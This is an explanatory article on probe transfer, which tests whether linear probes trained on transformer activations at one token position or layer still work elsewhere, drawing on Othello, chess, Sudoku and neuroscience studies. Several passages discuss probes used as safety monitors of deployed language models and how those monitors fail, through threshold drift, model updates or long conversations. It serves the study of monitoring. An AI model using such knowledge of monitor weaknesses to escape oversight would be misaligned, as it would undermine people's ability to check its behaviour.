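# Probe transfer across token positions and layers as a test of whether a network keeps state in one format

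## State, activations and probes

Probe transfer tests whether a neural network represents a fact in the same format at different points in its computation. A researcher trains a small classifier, the probe, to recover the fact from the network's internal numbers at one point, then applies it unchanged at another. The method suits networks that process sequences, such as the moves of a game or the words of a conversation, because the facts worth recovering change as the sequence goes on. If the probe still works fifty moves later, the network may have used one format throughout. If it stops working, the format may have changed, but the probe can also fail for other reasons.

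### The grid of activations

The networks in question are mostly transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. A transformer receives a sequence of tokens, which may be words, pieces of words or, in a model of a game, single moves. It looks up a starting vector (a list of numbers) for each token, and every layer then adds something to that vector. The running total is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of networks, give an update rule that for layer ℓ and token position t comes to

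h(ℓ, t) = h(ℓ−1, t) + attention output + MLP output

if one leaves out a rescaling step. The MLP, or multi-layer perceptron, is a small network that works on one position at a time and applies the same weights at every position. Attention is the part that moves information between positions. In a causal transformer, the kind that predicts the next token, attention at position t can draw on positions up to t and on nothing later.

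One pass over T tokens through L layers yields an L × T grid of vectors. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) describe the activations of Othello-GPT this way. Othello-GPT is a small transformer they trained on lists of Othello moves. It has 8 layers, so an opening of 20 moves produces 160 vectors of 512 numbers each. Later tokens don't affect the vectors at earlier tokens, so a single finished game supplies the activations for every shorter opening it contains, which is convenient for comparing positions.

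Each layer applies the same weights at every token position, but the weights differ from layer to layer. The layers are linked because each adds its output to the residual stream, the vector carried through the network at each position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this stream as a channel through which layers communicate, where information added to part of the vector stays there unless another layer deletes it. The paper also reports hints that some components delete information by adding its negative.

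This persistence is a reason to expect a fact to look similar in neighbouring layers, but it does not guarantee it. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* argues that people read too much into the fact that each layer adds its output to the stream. Each layer responds nonlinearly to what is already there, so an extra vector at one layer also changes what all the later layers add. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether a direction in the stream keeps its meaning in later layers.

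### State

State means the facts about a described or simulated world that hold at a given point in the sequence. Board games are useful for studying state because a short program can replay the moves and compute the true contents of every square.

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each new disc must trap one or more opposing discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the same colour, and the trapped discs change colour. Play starts with four discs in the centre, and Black moves first. Suppose the game opens F4, F5, D6.

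| After | Black discs | White discs | Square E5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the starting position | D4, E5 | D5, E4 | black |
| Black plays F4 | D4, E4, E5, F4 | D5 | black |
| White plays F5 | D4, E4, F4 | D5, E5, F5 | white |
| Black plays D6 | D4, D5, D6, E4, E5, F4 | F5 | black |

E5 has changed colour twice, but it does not appear in the list of moves. The four centre squares are full from the start, so no move can be played on them, and Othello-GPT's vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each of the other squares. A network that receives only the three moves can infer the colour of E5 only from how those moves interact.

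Li and colleagues point out that whether a square is black, white or empty is in general a nonlinear function of the input moves. Whether it is occupied at all is a linear function, because that depends only on whether the square's token has appeared. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, makes the same observation about chess, where the input is a string such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". Game state is a good target for a probe because a weighted sum of the raw moves cannot apply the rules of Othello. If a weighted sum of the activations gives the right colour, the network has already done most of the computation.

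Other tasks also have state. In Sudoku, which Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) study in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, the state includes which digits each row, column and box already contains. In ordinary text, the state is whatever the text has established so far. In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2025) aim to recover the proposition WorksAs(Greg, nurse) from a model's activations on the sentence "Greg is a nurse".

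### Linear probes

For a yes-or-no fact, such as "E5 is black", a linear probe computes

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here h is the activation vector at one point of the grid, and w is a list of weights of the same length. The product w·h multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results, b is a constant (the bias), and the sigmoid converts the total to a probability between 0 and 1. With w = (2, −1) and b = −1, the activation (1.5, 0.5) gives a total of 1.5 and a probability of about 0.82, while (0.5, 1) gives −1 and about 0.27. A total above zero counts as a "yes". Geometrically, w is a direction in activation space, and b sets how far along that direction an activation must lie to count as a yes. For a fact with more than two values, the probe has one weight vector per value. Karvonen's chess probes, for example, classify each square as having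 one of 13 possible contents.

A researcher trains a probe by adjusting w and b on activations with known labels, while the network's own weights stay fixed. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) compares probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. A fact is linearly decodable at a grid point if some choice of w and b predicts it well there on sequences not used to train the probe.

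Linear decodability requires more than the presence of information. Alain and Bengio note that processing can never add information about the input, yet linear probes for an image's class improve with depth. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, the error of their probes fell from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last block they measured. The pixels already contained all the information needed to tell the class, but not in a form that a weighted sum could extract.

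A stronger classifier can make the results harder to interpret. Nanda gives the extreme case in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*. A powerful enough probe could extract the list of moves from the activations and work out the board itself, and we would learn little about the network from its success. *Probing Classifiers*, a review by Belinkov (2021), describes a check by Hewitt and Liang, who trained probes on random labels as well as real ones. A probe that does well on random labels is memorising. The gap between the two scores tended to be large for linear probes and small for nonlinear ones.

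Even a linear probe needs a baseline. On Karvonen's 16-layer chess model, the best probes classified the contents of a square correctly 99.6% of the time. On a network of the same size with random weights, they still reached 74.7%, presumably because many squares are empty or hold the piece they started with. An accuracy of 75% on this task would therefore not be evidence that a network had learned to represent the board. A low score is also ambiguous, because the information may be absent from the activations or present in a form that no weighted sum can recover.

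### Decodability, shared format and use

Suppose a probe recovers the colour of E5 at layer 5 after move 10. Three further claims are easily confused but need separate experiments: that the colour can also be decoded after move 40, that the network encodes it in the same way at both points, and that the network relies on it to predict a move.

| Question | Procedure | What a "yes" looks like |
|---|---|---|
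| Is the fact decodable here? | Train and test a probe at the same grid point | High accuracy on unseen sequences |
| Does the network write it the same way there? | Train at one grid point, test unchanged at another | A score close to that of a probe trained at the second point |
| Does the network use it? | Alter the activations along the probe's direction | The output changes to fit the altered fact |

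Most probing studies train a new probe at each place they measure, so they test only whether the state can be decoded there. Karvonen trained a separate probe for every layer and square, with one set for White's moves and another for Black's, for a total of 2,048 probes on the 16-layer model. Probe accuracy peaked at layer 6 in an 8-layer model, while the 16-layer model did not reach comparable accuracy until layer 12. These results cannot show whether layers 12 and 13 represent the board in the same format, because each layer had its own probes.

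Suppose, as a toy example, that the activations have two coordinates. After move 10, the first coordinate is +1 when E5 is black and −1 when it is white, and the second carries something unrelated. After move 11, the two coordinates have swapped roles. A new probe trained at each position scores 100%, with w = (1, 0) at move 10 and w = (0, 1) at move 11, but the move-10 probe does no better than chance at move 11. Anyone who looked only at the two perfect scores would wrongly conclude that the representation was stable. For the 160 grid points of a 20-move Othello opening, training and testing a probe at each point gives 160 scores, while the full transfer matrix, which pairs every training point with every test point, has 25,600.

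A probe may decode information that the network does not use. Belinkov's review attributes this to the two-step procedure, in which the network is first trained on its task and the probe is then trained on the network's activations, without reference to its output. The review cites work by Ravichander and colleagues in which a probe could learn to predict a property that was not useful for the network's task.

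Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined a probe that separates true from false statements in Google's language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They split the model's activations into 16,384 learned components. Of the 100 components that the probe weighted most, only 12 were also among the 100 to which the model's True/False answer was most sensitive. Removing components high on both lists changed the answer on 13 to 27% of statements, depending on how many were removed. Removing the same number of components that ranked high only for the probe changed it on about 6%. Much of what the probe relied on therefore had little bearing on the answer, even though the probe was a good one. This result comes from one probe in one model.

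A network can keep information in one format without using it. A vector that layer 2 adds to the residual stream may stay unchanged up to layer 8, so that a probe transfers perfectly across the layers between, even though no component ever takes the vector as input. A network could also write a fact in different formats early and late in a sequence and use both, if it has components suited to each.

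### Why a shared format matters

Whether the format stays the same matters partly because it affects the network's own computation. Suppose a neuron in the layer 6 MLP activates when E5 is black because its incoming weights pick out one direction in the residual stream. Those weights are the same at every position. If the network represents E5 being black along that direction after both move 10 and move 40, one neuron works for both. If the direction changes, the network needs more neurons or an earlier step that converts one form into the other.

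Attention also gives some reason to expect a shared format. Elhage and colleagues describe an attention head (one of several parallel units in an attention layer) as applying one fixed linear map to whatever it copies, while the attention pattern determines only which positions it copies from. The head can therefore fetch a fact from any earlier position in the same way only if the fact has the same form at all of them. Nanda describes a similar arrangement in Othello-GPT, in which many early circuits jointly compute one model of the board and many late circuits each use it. These arguments from efficiency make a shared format likely where a network must retrieve the same fact repeatedly, but a large network has room for some waste.

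The argument is weaker for layers than for positions. Layers 5 and 7 have different weights, so each could be suited to a different format. Keeping one format across layers saves the network only the work of rewriting the state.

The other, practical reason is that probes are increasingly used to monitor deployed language models, as *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) notes, and a monitor has to work wherever the important text appears. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues developed probes that screen prompts to Google's Gemini models for attempted cyberattacks. The simplest design they compare applies one weight vector, at one middle layer, to every token of the prompt and averages the results. This design assumes that the same direction represents "harmful" at token 50 and at token 50,000.

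Probes that Kramár and colleagues trained on short prompts did worse on long ones. This does not necessarily mean that the format changed, because averaging over a long prompt also dilutes the signal from a short harmful passage. A probe design that uses the highest-scoring token instead of an average handled long prompts better.

*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a more troubling case for monitors. The researchers fitted a probe to separate factual from non-factual answers to yes-or-no questions in Gemma 3, another Google model. They then replayed a long conversation about machine consciousness before asking more questions. On general science, such as whether sound travels through a vacuum, the probe worked about as well as before. On questions close to the conversation, such as "Do you experience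 qualia?", its scores reversed, so answers the researchers counted as factual were scored as non-factual.

It is more likely that the direction kept its meaning and the model's treatment of that one topic changed than that the format flipped partway through the conversation. The same probe, at the same late point in the conversation, still sorted the science questions correctly, which it could not have done if the whole code for factuality had changed sign. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the model takes on a role cued by the conversation. An observer who used the probe to judge what is factual would still be misled, even if the format had not changed.

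## How a transfer test is run and scored

Lampinen and colleagues tried one probe in two settings, whereas a full transfer test trains a probe at every point of interest and tests each one at all the others. The method comes from neuroscience, where *Characterizing the dynamics of mental representations* (King and Dehaene, 2014) called it temporal generalization.

King and Dehaene worked with recordings of brain activity over time. They also simulated a process that stays active, a chain of separate processes, and a process that returns later. These three cases looked identical when each classifier was scored only at its own training time. Testing every classifier on data from all the other times showed the differences between them.

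A transformer is easier to study this way than a brain because all its activations are available and the same input gives essentially the same activations each time. Transfer can also be tested across its layers, in addition to token positions.

### From sequences to a matrix

The researcher first picks a state variable and the positions at which it has a definite value. A chess move such as e2e4 may reach the network as two tokens, e2 and e4, and the piece has no definite location between them. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) therefore trains and scores its board probes only on the token that completes a move, and it uses an outside program, not the network, to identify those tokens. The variable must also vary across examples at every position tested. By the end of a solved Sudoku, every row contains every digit, so a probe for "row 3 contains a 7"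 has no negative cases.

Training and test data must come from different sequences. The boards after moves 10 and 11 of one game are nearly identical, so a probe trained on one and tested on the other could succeed by recognising the game. King and Wyart (2021), in *The Human Brain Encodes a Chronicle of Visual Events*, showed people images in sequences of eight and kept all the images from a sequence in the same set. King and Dehaene require unseen test data in every cell of the matrix, including the cells where training and test times differ. In Othello, even splitting by game is too weak for the first moves, because only 12 two-move openings exist and all of them will appear in both sets.

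Next, the researcher trains a native probe at each grid point and freezes it along with its preprocessing. Many pipelines subtract the mean activation and divide by the standard deviation before fitting a probe. If the researcher recomputes these statistics at the test position, the probe is no longer frozen, and they unknowingly correct for any offset shift.

Scoring every frozen probe at every point fills in the transfer matrix. By King and Dehaene's convention, each row is a training point and each column a test point, so the native scores lie on the diagonal. Here is an invented example for the colour of one Othello square at one layer, scored by AUC (the chance that the probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one):

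| Trained after | Tested after move 10 | Move 20 | Move 30 | Move 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move 10 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Move 20 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Move 30 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Move 40 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

The colour looks equally easy to decode all along the diagonal, but the other cells suggest that the format changes somewhere between moves 20 and 30.

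Few studies test every pair of layers and every pair of positions. Kniazev and Fijalkow trained 243 yes-or-no probes on their Sudoku model, each to detect whether a particular digit was present in a particular row, column or box. They used 5,120 puzzles for training and 1,280 for scoring. They computed the whole matrix for layers, but for positions they trained only at the marker that ends the list of clues and tested at every later step. This gives a single row of the position matrix for each layer they probed, which is not enough to tell whether a probe trained late in the solution would work early.

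### Ceilings and floors

A frozen probe's off-diagonal AUC should be judged against the score of a native probe, one trained at the test point, because the frozen probe will rarely beat it. If the frozen probe scores 0.80, the loss is tiny when the native probe scores 0.81 and large when it scores 0.99. Comparing the frozen probe with its own score at the training point is misleading, because a drop may only mean that the fact is harder to decode at the test point, not that the format has changed. *Testing the generalization of neural representations* recommends always reporting the native result and, where possible, working out how much transfer identical formats would produce. It also warns that statistically significant transfer alone is not strong evidence of a shared representation.

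The floor is the accuracy one could reach without the network's learned computation. Position alone gives one floor, because late in an Othello game "occupied" is a good guess for any square. A probe on the raw list of moves gives a higher one. In *From Thought to Action*, Zhang, Lévy and colleagues (2025) decoded typed letters from brain recordings. They reported accuracy as the margin over a dummy classifier because some letters are much more common than others.

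Transfer scores need their own baseline, because transfer can occur even in a network that has learned nothing. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026), frozen probes for an injected disturbance transferred to new numbered text with 20.6 to 28.9% accuracy in networks with random weights. Accuracy fell to between 11.1 and 12.2% when the researchers removed the numbering from the same text, so some of the transfer depended on the layout of the input. A fair baseline goes through the same steps as the probe, with training at one point and testing at the other without retraining.

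With both limits in hand, the share of the native performance that survives is

(transfer score − floor) / (native score − floor).

Probes on Karvonen's chess models reach 99.6% accuracy when the model is trained and 74.7% when it is random. With those figures as the ceiling and floor, a frozen probe that scored 87% would keep only about half of the native probe's gain over the floor.

### Which score to use

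Suppose a frozen probe gives totals of 1, 2 and 3 on three boards where E5 is black, and −1, −2 and −3 on three where it is white. At a later move, a shift in the average activation adds 4 to every total. All six totals are then above zero, so the probe classifies E5 as black every time and its accuracy drops from 100% to 50%. Squared error, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the truth, rises from 0.03 to 0.37. AUC stays at 1 because every board where E5 is black still scores above every board where it is white.

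Exact match drops the most because it counts a prediction as right only if every answer in a set is right. Kniazev and Fijalkow apply it to whether each of the 27 rows, columns and boxes contains a given digit. If errors are independent, all 27 answers are right 58% of the time when each is right 98% of the time, and only 6% of the time when each is right 90% of the time. In their Sudoku model, the exact match of frozen probes fell towards zero as the solution progressed, while AUC stayed near 1.

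Away from the diagonal, a classifier may put every case in the same category, so King and Dehaene prefer AUC. When the probe predicts a quantity rather than a yes-or-no fact, correlation serves a similar purpose, since adding a constant to the predictions or multiplying them by a positive number leaves it unchanged. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) uses correlation for its layer-by-layer matrix.

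AUC is independent of the threshold only within a single test point. If a researcher pools the scores from moves 10 and 40 before computing it, an offset shift between them lowers the AUC. AUC also saturates when a fact is very easy to decode. The direction that carries the fact can then rotate a long way before any positive case scores below a negative one, so an AUC of 1 does not prove that the direction stayed the same.

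A probe can have a good AUC and still work poorly as a monitor. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) reports a probe moved between 20 domains. Its AUC barely changed, from 0.952 within a domain to 0.943 across domains. Its average accuracy at a fixed threshold fell only from 0.903 to 0.880, but in the worst cases accuracy was 0.556, close to guessing. A threshold set to give a 5% false-alarm rate in one domain gave a median rate of 7% in the others, but more than 25% in the worst 5% of cases. It is best to report a thresholded score alongside AUC, and the spread as well as the mean.

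### The repair ladder

A poor score from the frozen probe means that something changed. To find out what, the researcher refits progressively more of the probe on training sequences at the test point and records at which stage the score on unseen sequences recovers.

| Rung | What the researcher refits | What a recovery at this rung suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen probe | Nothing | No change that matters to the probe |
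| Refitted bias | One constant | An offset shift, or a fact that has become more or less common |
| Refitted bias and scale | Two numbers | A change in the spread of the scores, or a reversed sign if the new scale is negative |
| Fitted linear map | One map from the new activations to the old, for many facts at once | A rotation or another linear change common to those facts |
| Full retraining | Every weight and the bias | A change that the map missed, perhaps specific to this fact |

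If the retrained probe also fails, the fact is not linearly decodable at that point, so the test provides no evidence about its linear format there.

The bias can be repaired with few labelled examples. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) trained probes to detect when a video-language model had seen enough of a video to answer a question. In seven test conditions where the proportion of positive cases had shifted, accuracy with the old threshold was on average 23 percentage points lower than with the best possible one. Refitting on eight labelled videos recovered 92.7% of that loss. The refitting method also mattered. In one condition, refitting only the bias reached an accuracy of 0.86, while a rule that balances hits against false alarms reached 0.70 from the same eight labels.

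Those failures came with a change in how common the positive cases were, so a recovery at this rung does not by itself prove that the activations moved. Comparing the probe's average scores at the two points, separately for positive and negative cases, helps distinguish the two explanations. An offset shift moves both averages by the same amount, while a change in frequency alone leaves them unchanged.

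Refitting the scale as well corrects the probabilities, so it can lower the squared error, but it cannot improve AUC if the scale is positive. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) states that any strictly increasing transformation of the scores leaves AUC unchanged. A negative scale reverses the order of the scores, so an AUC of 0.02 becomes 0.98.

The linear map is the rung that is easiest to misuse. If a map turns a new activation h into Ah + c, where A is a matrix and c a constant vector, the frozen probe computes

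w·(Ah + c) + b = (Aᵀw)·h + (w·c + b),

which is just another linear probe. A researcher who fits A to the labels for E5 has retrained the E5 probe under another name. The map has to come from elsewhere, for example from the other 63 squares, or the researcher has to restrict it to rotations.

*MetaOthello* (2026) takes the second approach to compare game variants within one transformer. The weight vectors of probes for the DelFlank variant had a cosine similarity of about 0.67 with those for ordinary Othello, where 1 means the same direction. Applying the best-fitting rotation raised this above 0.90 in most layers. This is consistent with the two games sharing one board code in different orientations, but a rotation in 512 dimensions has 130,816 free parameters and can map any set of perpendicular unit vectors exactly onto any other set of the same size. Fitting the rotation on some squares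 and testing it on the rest would give stronger evidence.

After a language model is updated, some probes have needed only a new threshold, while others have needed full retraining. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026), an update pushed the false-alarm rate off target, but the problem was the threshold, since full retraining changed AUC by a median of no more than 0.01. The paper also cites work by Duan in which frozen probes did lose AUC and retraining recovered a median of 98% of the loss. How well intermediate repairs work can depend on details of the probe. A rotation-based map calibrated better than the alternative in 6 of 7 model pairs under one setting of the probe's regularisation (the penalty on large weights), but in only 2 of 7 under another.

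### Reading the shape of the matrix

A square of uniformly high scores suggests one lasting format. If scores are high only near the diagonal, the format keeps changing, and each probe works only briefly. *Neural dynamics of phoneme sequences reveal position-invariant code for content and order* quantifies the difference by comparing how long the average classifier works with how long the fact is decodable. In Zhang and colleagues' typing data, the average classifier for letters worked for 280 milliseconds, while letters were decodable for 1.1 seconds.

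Blocks along the diagonal, as in the invented Othello matrix, suggest a few stable formats with abrupt changes between them. Hebart, Bankson and colleagues (2018), in *The representational dynamics of task and object processing in humans*, found such blocks in brain recordings of people who saw a task cue and then an object. They inferred that the representation of the task changed format when the object appeared. Their matrix also had patches of transfer between the blocks, so part of the earlier format survived or returned.

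A score well below chance, such as 0.1, means that the probe detects the fact with its sign reversed, because a probe with no information about the answer scores about 0.5. King and Dehaene describe several brain studies with such reversals and leave their cause open.

Matrices can also be asymmetric, with better transfer from A to B than from B to A. Unequal noise is enough to cause this, so asymmetry alone doesn't show that one format contains the other. van den Hurk and Op de Beeck (2019), in *Generalization asymmetry in multivariate cross-classification*, simulated two datasets with the same underlying pattern and different noise levels. Training on the noisy dataset and testing on the clean one worked better than the reverse, by more than 10% when the noise levels were far apart. King and Dehaene's simulation of a slowly growing signal gave the opposite asymmetry, so the direction depends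 on the set-up. With thousands of training sequences, van den Hurk and Op de Beeck's direction seems more likely, because training averages the noise over many examples while each test activation keeps all of its noise. Comparing each score with the ceiling for its column removes much of this effect. Some asymmetry may remain, since their simulations also produced it at equal noise levels when the informative features of one dataset were a subset of the other's.

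### The stable-noise assumption

Hebart and colleagues write that failed transfer indicates a different format only "under the assumption of stable noise". In brain recordings, noise includes head movements and heartbeats. In a transformer, it is everything in the activation, apart from the state being probed, that varies from one sequence to the next, such as the contents of the other squares. This noise is likely to change as a game goes on.

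Hebart and Baker (2017) explain why changes in noise matter. More noise at the test point lowers the frozen probe's score, but it also lowers the score of the native probe trained there, so the problem is visible in the native score. A change in how noise is correlated across coordinates can make transfer fail even when both native probes score perfectly.

In a simple example, an activation has two coordinates. The first is s + n, where s is +1 if E5 is black and −1 if it is white, and n is unrelated noise with a standard deviation of 2. The second is n alone. A probe with weights (1, −1) subtracts the noise and recovers s exactly. Suppose that at a later position the second coordinate is −n instead. The old probe then computes s + 2n, and its AUC falls to about 0.64 if the noise is Gaussian, while a new probe with weights (1, 1) recovers s exactly. The network writes the colour of E5 in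 the same way at both positions, as a change of 2 in the first coordinate, and only the sign of the noise in the second coordinate has changed. A neuron in the network with incoming weights (1, −1) would fail at the later position just as the old probe does.

A cruder probe, whose weights are the average activation for black minus the average for white, can expose this case. It points along the first coordinate at both positions and does not cancel the noise. Its AUC is only 0.76, but that score stays the same when the probe is moved to the other position.

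## Why a frozen probe fails: offset, scale, sign and rotation

Other changes would hurt even the cruder probe. To work out which ones, and how badly, it helps to split the activation at one grid point into parts:

h = m + s·a·u + ε

The state s is +1 if E5 is black and −1 if it is white. The vector m is the average activation at that grid point, u is a direction of length 1, a is how far the state shifts the activation along u, and ε is noise. The values of m, a and u may depend on the token position and the layer.

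This simple version is enough to show how an offset shift, a change of scale, a reversed sign and a rotation each affect a frozen probe, though real activations are more complicated. For example, a square with three possible contents needs more than one direction, and the noise may depend on the state.

### The frozen probe's score

Let the subscript 0 stand for the training point and 1 for the test point, and assume for now that the noise is Gaussian, with the same standard deviation σ in every direction. The best linear probe at the training point has weights along u₀ and a threshold halfway between the two classes, so its score is u₀·(h − m₀). For an activation from the test point, this comes to

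score = δ + s·a₁·cos θ + noise

Here θ is the angle between u₀ and u₁, and δ = u₀·(m₁ − m₀) is the part of the offset shift that lies along the probe's direction. The noise still has standard deviation σ. Since a score above zero counts as "black",

balanced accuracy = ½·Φ((a₁·cos θ + δ)/σ) + ½·Φ((a₁·cos θ − δ)/σ)

AUC = Φ(√2·a₁·cos θ/σ)

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on black squares and the accuracy on white ones. The AUC formula follows from subtracting a random white score from a random black one. The difference has mean 2a₁·cos θ and standard deviation √2·σ, and δ cancels out, which is why an offset shift leaves AUC alone.

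With a/σ = 3 and no change between the two points, the probe is right 99.9% of the time. An offset shift of δ = a cuts this to 75%, and δ = 2a cuts it to 50%, because every white square now scores like a black one. The Sudoku model's frozen probes have a threshold problem of this kind, since their AUC stays high while exact match collapses. Only the part of the shift along u₀ matters, so the average activation can change a lot while the probe still transfers almost perfectly. In 512 dimensions, a shift of 20σ in a random direction typically has a component of about 0.9σ along any given probe, and accuracy stays at 99%.

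Halving the strength a lowers the frozen probe's accuracy to 93%. A native probe at the test point also drops to 93%, so the signal is weaker, but the old probe decodes it as well as the native one does. If the whole activation grows, including the noise, the state remains just as easy to decode, but the average grows too, which moves the best threshold away from the one the probe learned. For a probe whose training average satisfies u₀·m₀ = 2a, doubling every activation reduces accuracy to 75% and leaves AUC unchanged.

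A reversed sign is a rotation by 180°. The probe is then wrong about as often as it used to be right, which happens to a black-versus-white probe on Othello-GPT at every move.

### How much rotation a probe tolerates

With a/σ = 3 and no offset shift, a rotation has the following effect. A native probe would score 99.9% in every row.

| Angle between old and new direction | Balanced accuracy of the frozen probe | AUC |
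|---|---|---|
| 0° | 99.9% | 1.000 |
| 30° | 99.5% | 1.000 |
| 60° | 93.3% | 0.983 |
| 90° | 50.0% | 0.500 |
| 120° | 6.7% | 0.017 |
| 180° | 0.1% | 0.000 |

A small rotation reduces accuracy only slightly because the cosine of a small angle is close to 1, and the reduction is smaller still when the fact is easy to decode. A frozen probe stays at least 95% accurate up to a rotation of 57° if a/σ is 3, 71° if it is 5, and about 80° if it is 10. Unrelated directions in 512 dimensions are nearly always between 80° and 100° apart, so a very clear signal can rotate until it has little in common with its old direction before the probe's accuracy drops noticeably. Good transfer therefore shows only that the new code still has a usable component along the old direction.

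Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, measured both the angle and the loss. The probes were transferred between models, not positions, but the same formulas apply. Tsatsos trained probes on four base language models to separate unsafe prompts from safe ones with similar alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. Tsatsos then applied each probe, unchanged, to two successors of its base model. One was the developer's chat model, and the other was a "distilled" model that DeepSeek made by training the base model further on text from R1, DeepSeek's stronger reasoning model.

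To measure rotation, Tsatsos subtracted the average activation on safe prompts from the average on unsafe ones and compared this direction across models. The direction rotated by 17° to 35°, but the AUC of the transferred probes changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. For the distilled version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the angle was 34.9° and a newly trained probe had an AUC of 0.881. The cosine formula predicts about 0.83 for the transferred probe, but its measured AUC was 0.875.

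In all four distilled models, the old probe kept more of the separation between the classes than expected from the angle (88 to 98%, against 82 to 86%). This is probably because the probe's weights did not point exactly along the difference between the class averages, and a rotation in directions perpendicular to the weights does not affect the score. Tsatsos treats this pattern as exploratory because it is based on four models.

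In the same study, a stronger signal also hid a rotation. The base model's probe had an AUC of 0.899 on the base model and 0.926 on the chat version of Qwen2.5-14B, although the direction had turned by 17°. The two classes had become easier to separate, and a new probe trained on the chat model reached 0.951. The frozen probe therefore scored 0.027 higher than it had on the base model, but 0.025 lower than the new probe.

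The thresholds transferred less well. On a separate set of prompts, the probes flagged 29 to 42% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous when applied to the base models they were trained on. Applied to the distilled models with the same threshold, they flagged 38 to 68%, while the AUC on that set changed by at most 0.042. An offset shift towards "unsafe" would produce both results.

### Probe weights are not the encoding direction

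A native probe's weights match the encoding direction u only under special conditions, such as noise that is equally strong in all directions. In general, the best weights are proportional to Σ⁻¹u, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the noise, which describes how the noise in each coordinate varies with the noise in every other. Training a native probe at every point and comparing the weight vectors by cosine similarity would therefore not be a reliable way to compare encoding directions, although it would be less work than moving probes between points.

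Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, give an example with two coordinates. The class averages are (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), so only the first coordinate carries information about the class. The noise has variance 1.02 in the first coordinate and 0.15 in the second, with a covariance of −0.30. The best weights are proportional to (1, 2), which is 63° away from the encoding direction (1, 0). The second coordinate gets the larger weight because adding twice its value to the first cancels much of the noise in the first.

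Suppose the example has a second position where the class averages are the same but the covariance is +0.30 instead of −0.30. The best weights there are proportional to (1, −2), and their cosine similarity with the old weights is −0.6. The encoding direction hasn't moved, and the frozen probe still has an accuracy of 81%, down from 99%, although the cosine similarity alone might suggest that the code had nearly reversed.

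Haufe and colleagues also show how to recover an encoding direction, which they call an activation pattern, from the weights. For a single probe, the pattern is proportional to the covariance matrix of the activations multiplied by the weights. In their example, if the classes are equally common, this matrix has rows (3.27, −0.30) and (−0.30, 0.15). Multiplying it by (1, 2) gives (2.67, 0), which points along the first coordinate, as it should. In a board game, however, black squares tend to have black neighbours, so the pattern for E5 includes some of the code for the squares around it and can change when the usual layout of the board changes.

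Limited training data and regularisation add further differences between probes. In Tsatsos's distilled models, the cosine similarity between old and new probe weights was 0.67 to 0.77, lower than the 0.82 to 0.86 between the differences of averages. Tsatsos treats the weight similarities as lower bounds on agreement and recommends measuring transfer directly. When the coordinates were not rescaled, the similarity between the differences of averages in one model ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on which prompts were left out, because a few coordinates with huge values dominated it.

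### A code that keeps turning

A rotation might also continue with every move. Suppose u turns by 30° in one plane at each move, with a/σ = 3 as before. A probe trained at move 10 loses little accuracy at moves 11 and 12. At move 13, after a turn of 90°, it does no better than chance. At move 16 it is wrong almost every time, and at move 22 it is right again. Native probes score 99.9% at every move. In the full transfer matrix, each score depends only on the number of moves between training and test, so high and low scores form stripes parallel to the diagonal. A researcher who tested only at moves 10, 22 and 34 would see no drop in accuracy and miss the rotation.

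To test whether one rule governs all the changes, the researcher can learn the rule from one step and see whether it predicts the others. Retraining at every move would recover the accuracy without testing this. The researcher estimates the encoding directions of many squares at moves 10 and 11 and fits a rotation R that carries the first set onto the second. Applying R once to the weights of the move-10 probe should give a working probe for move 11, applying it twice should give one for move 12, and so on, with no further fitting. If these probes stay close to the native scores and the plain frozen probe doesn't, the code follows a repeating rule. If R works only for the step it was fitted on, the format may still be changing, but not by the same rotation each time.

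The fit needs many squares because infinitely many rotations carry one given vector onto another, and they send it to different places on the next move. Small errors also add up. An estimate of 28° per move instead of 30° is off by a harmless 12° after six moves, but after 45 moves it is off by 90° and the probe is useless. Success over long distances is therefore strong evidence for a rule, though a decline is only weak evidence against one. The average activation may also change at each move, so AUC is the safer score unless the researcher models the offset too.

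The result depends on whether the code rotates with every token or with the time since the network last updated the fact in question. E5 may have changed colour one move ago or thirty moves ago, and a transfer matrix indexed by move number groups these cases together.

### Speech sounds in the brain and in a predictive network

The brain's code for a speech sound changes with the time since the sound began. In *Neural dynamics of phoneme sequences reveal position-invariant code for content and order*, 21 people listened to stories for two hours while sensors recorded the magnetic fields around their heads. Phonetic features, such as whether a sound is voiced, were decodable for about 300 milliseconds, but any one decoder worked for only about 80. The average sound in the stories lasted 78 milliseconds, so the brain was processing several sounds at once, each in a pattern that depended on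 how long ago it began. The researchers could also use the recordings to estimate how long ago a sound began, and their estimates had a correlation of 0.87 with the true times.

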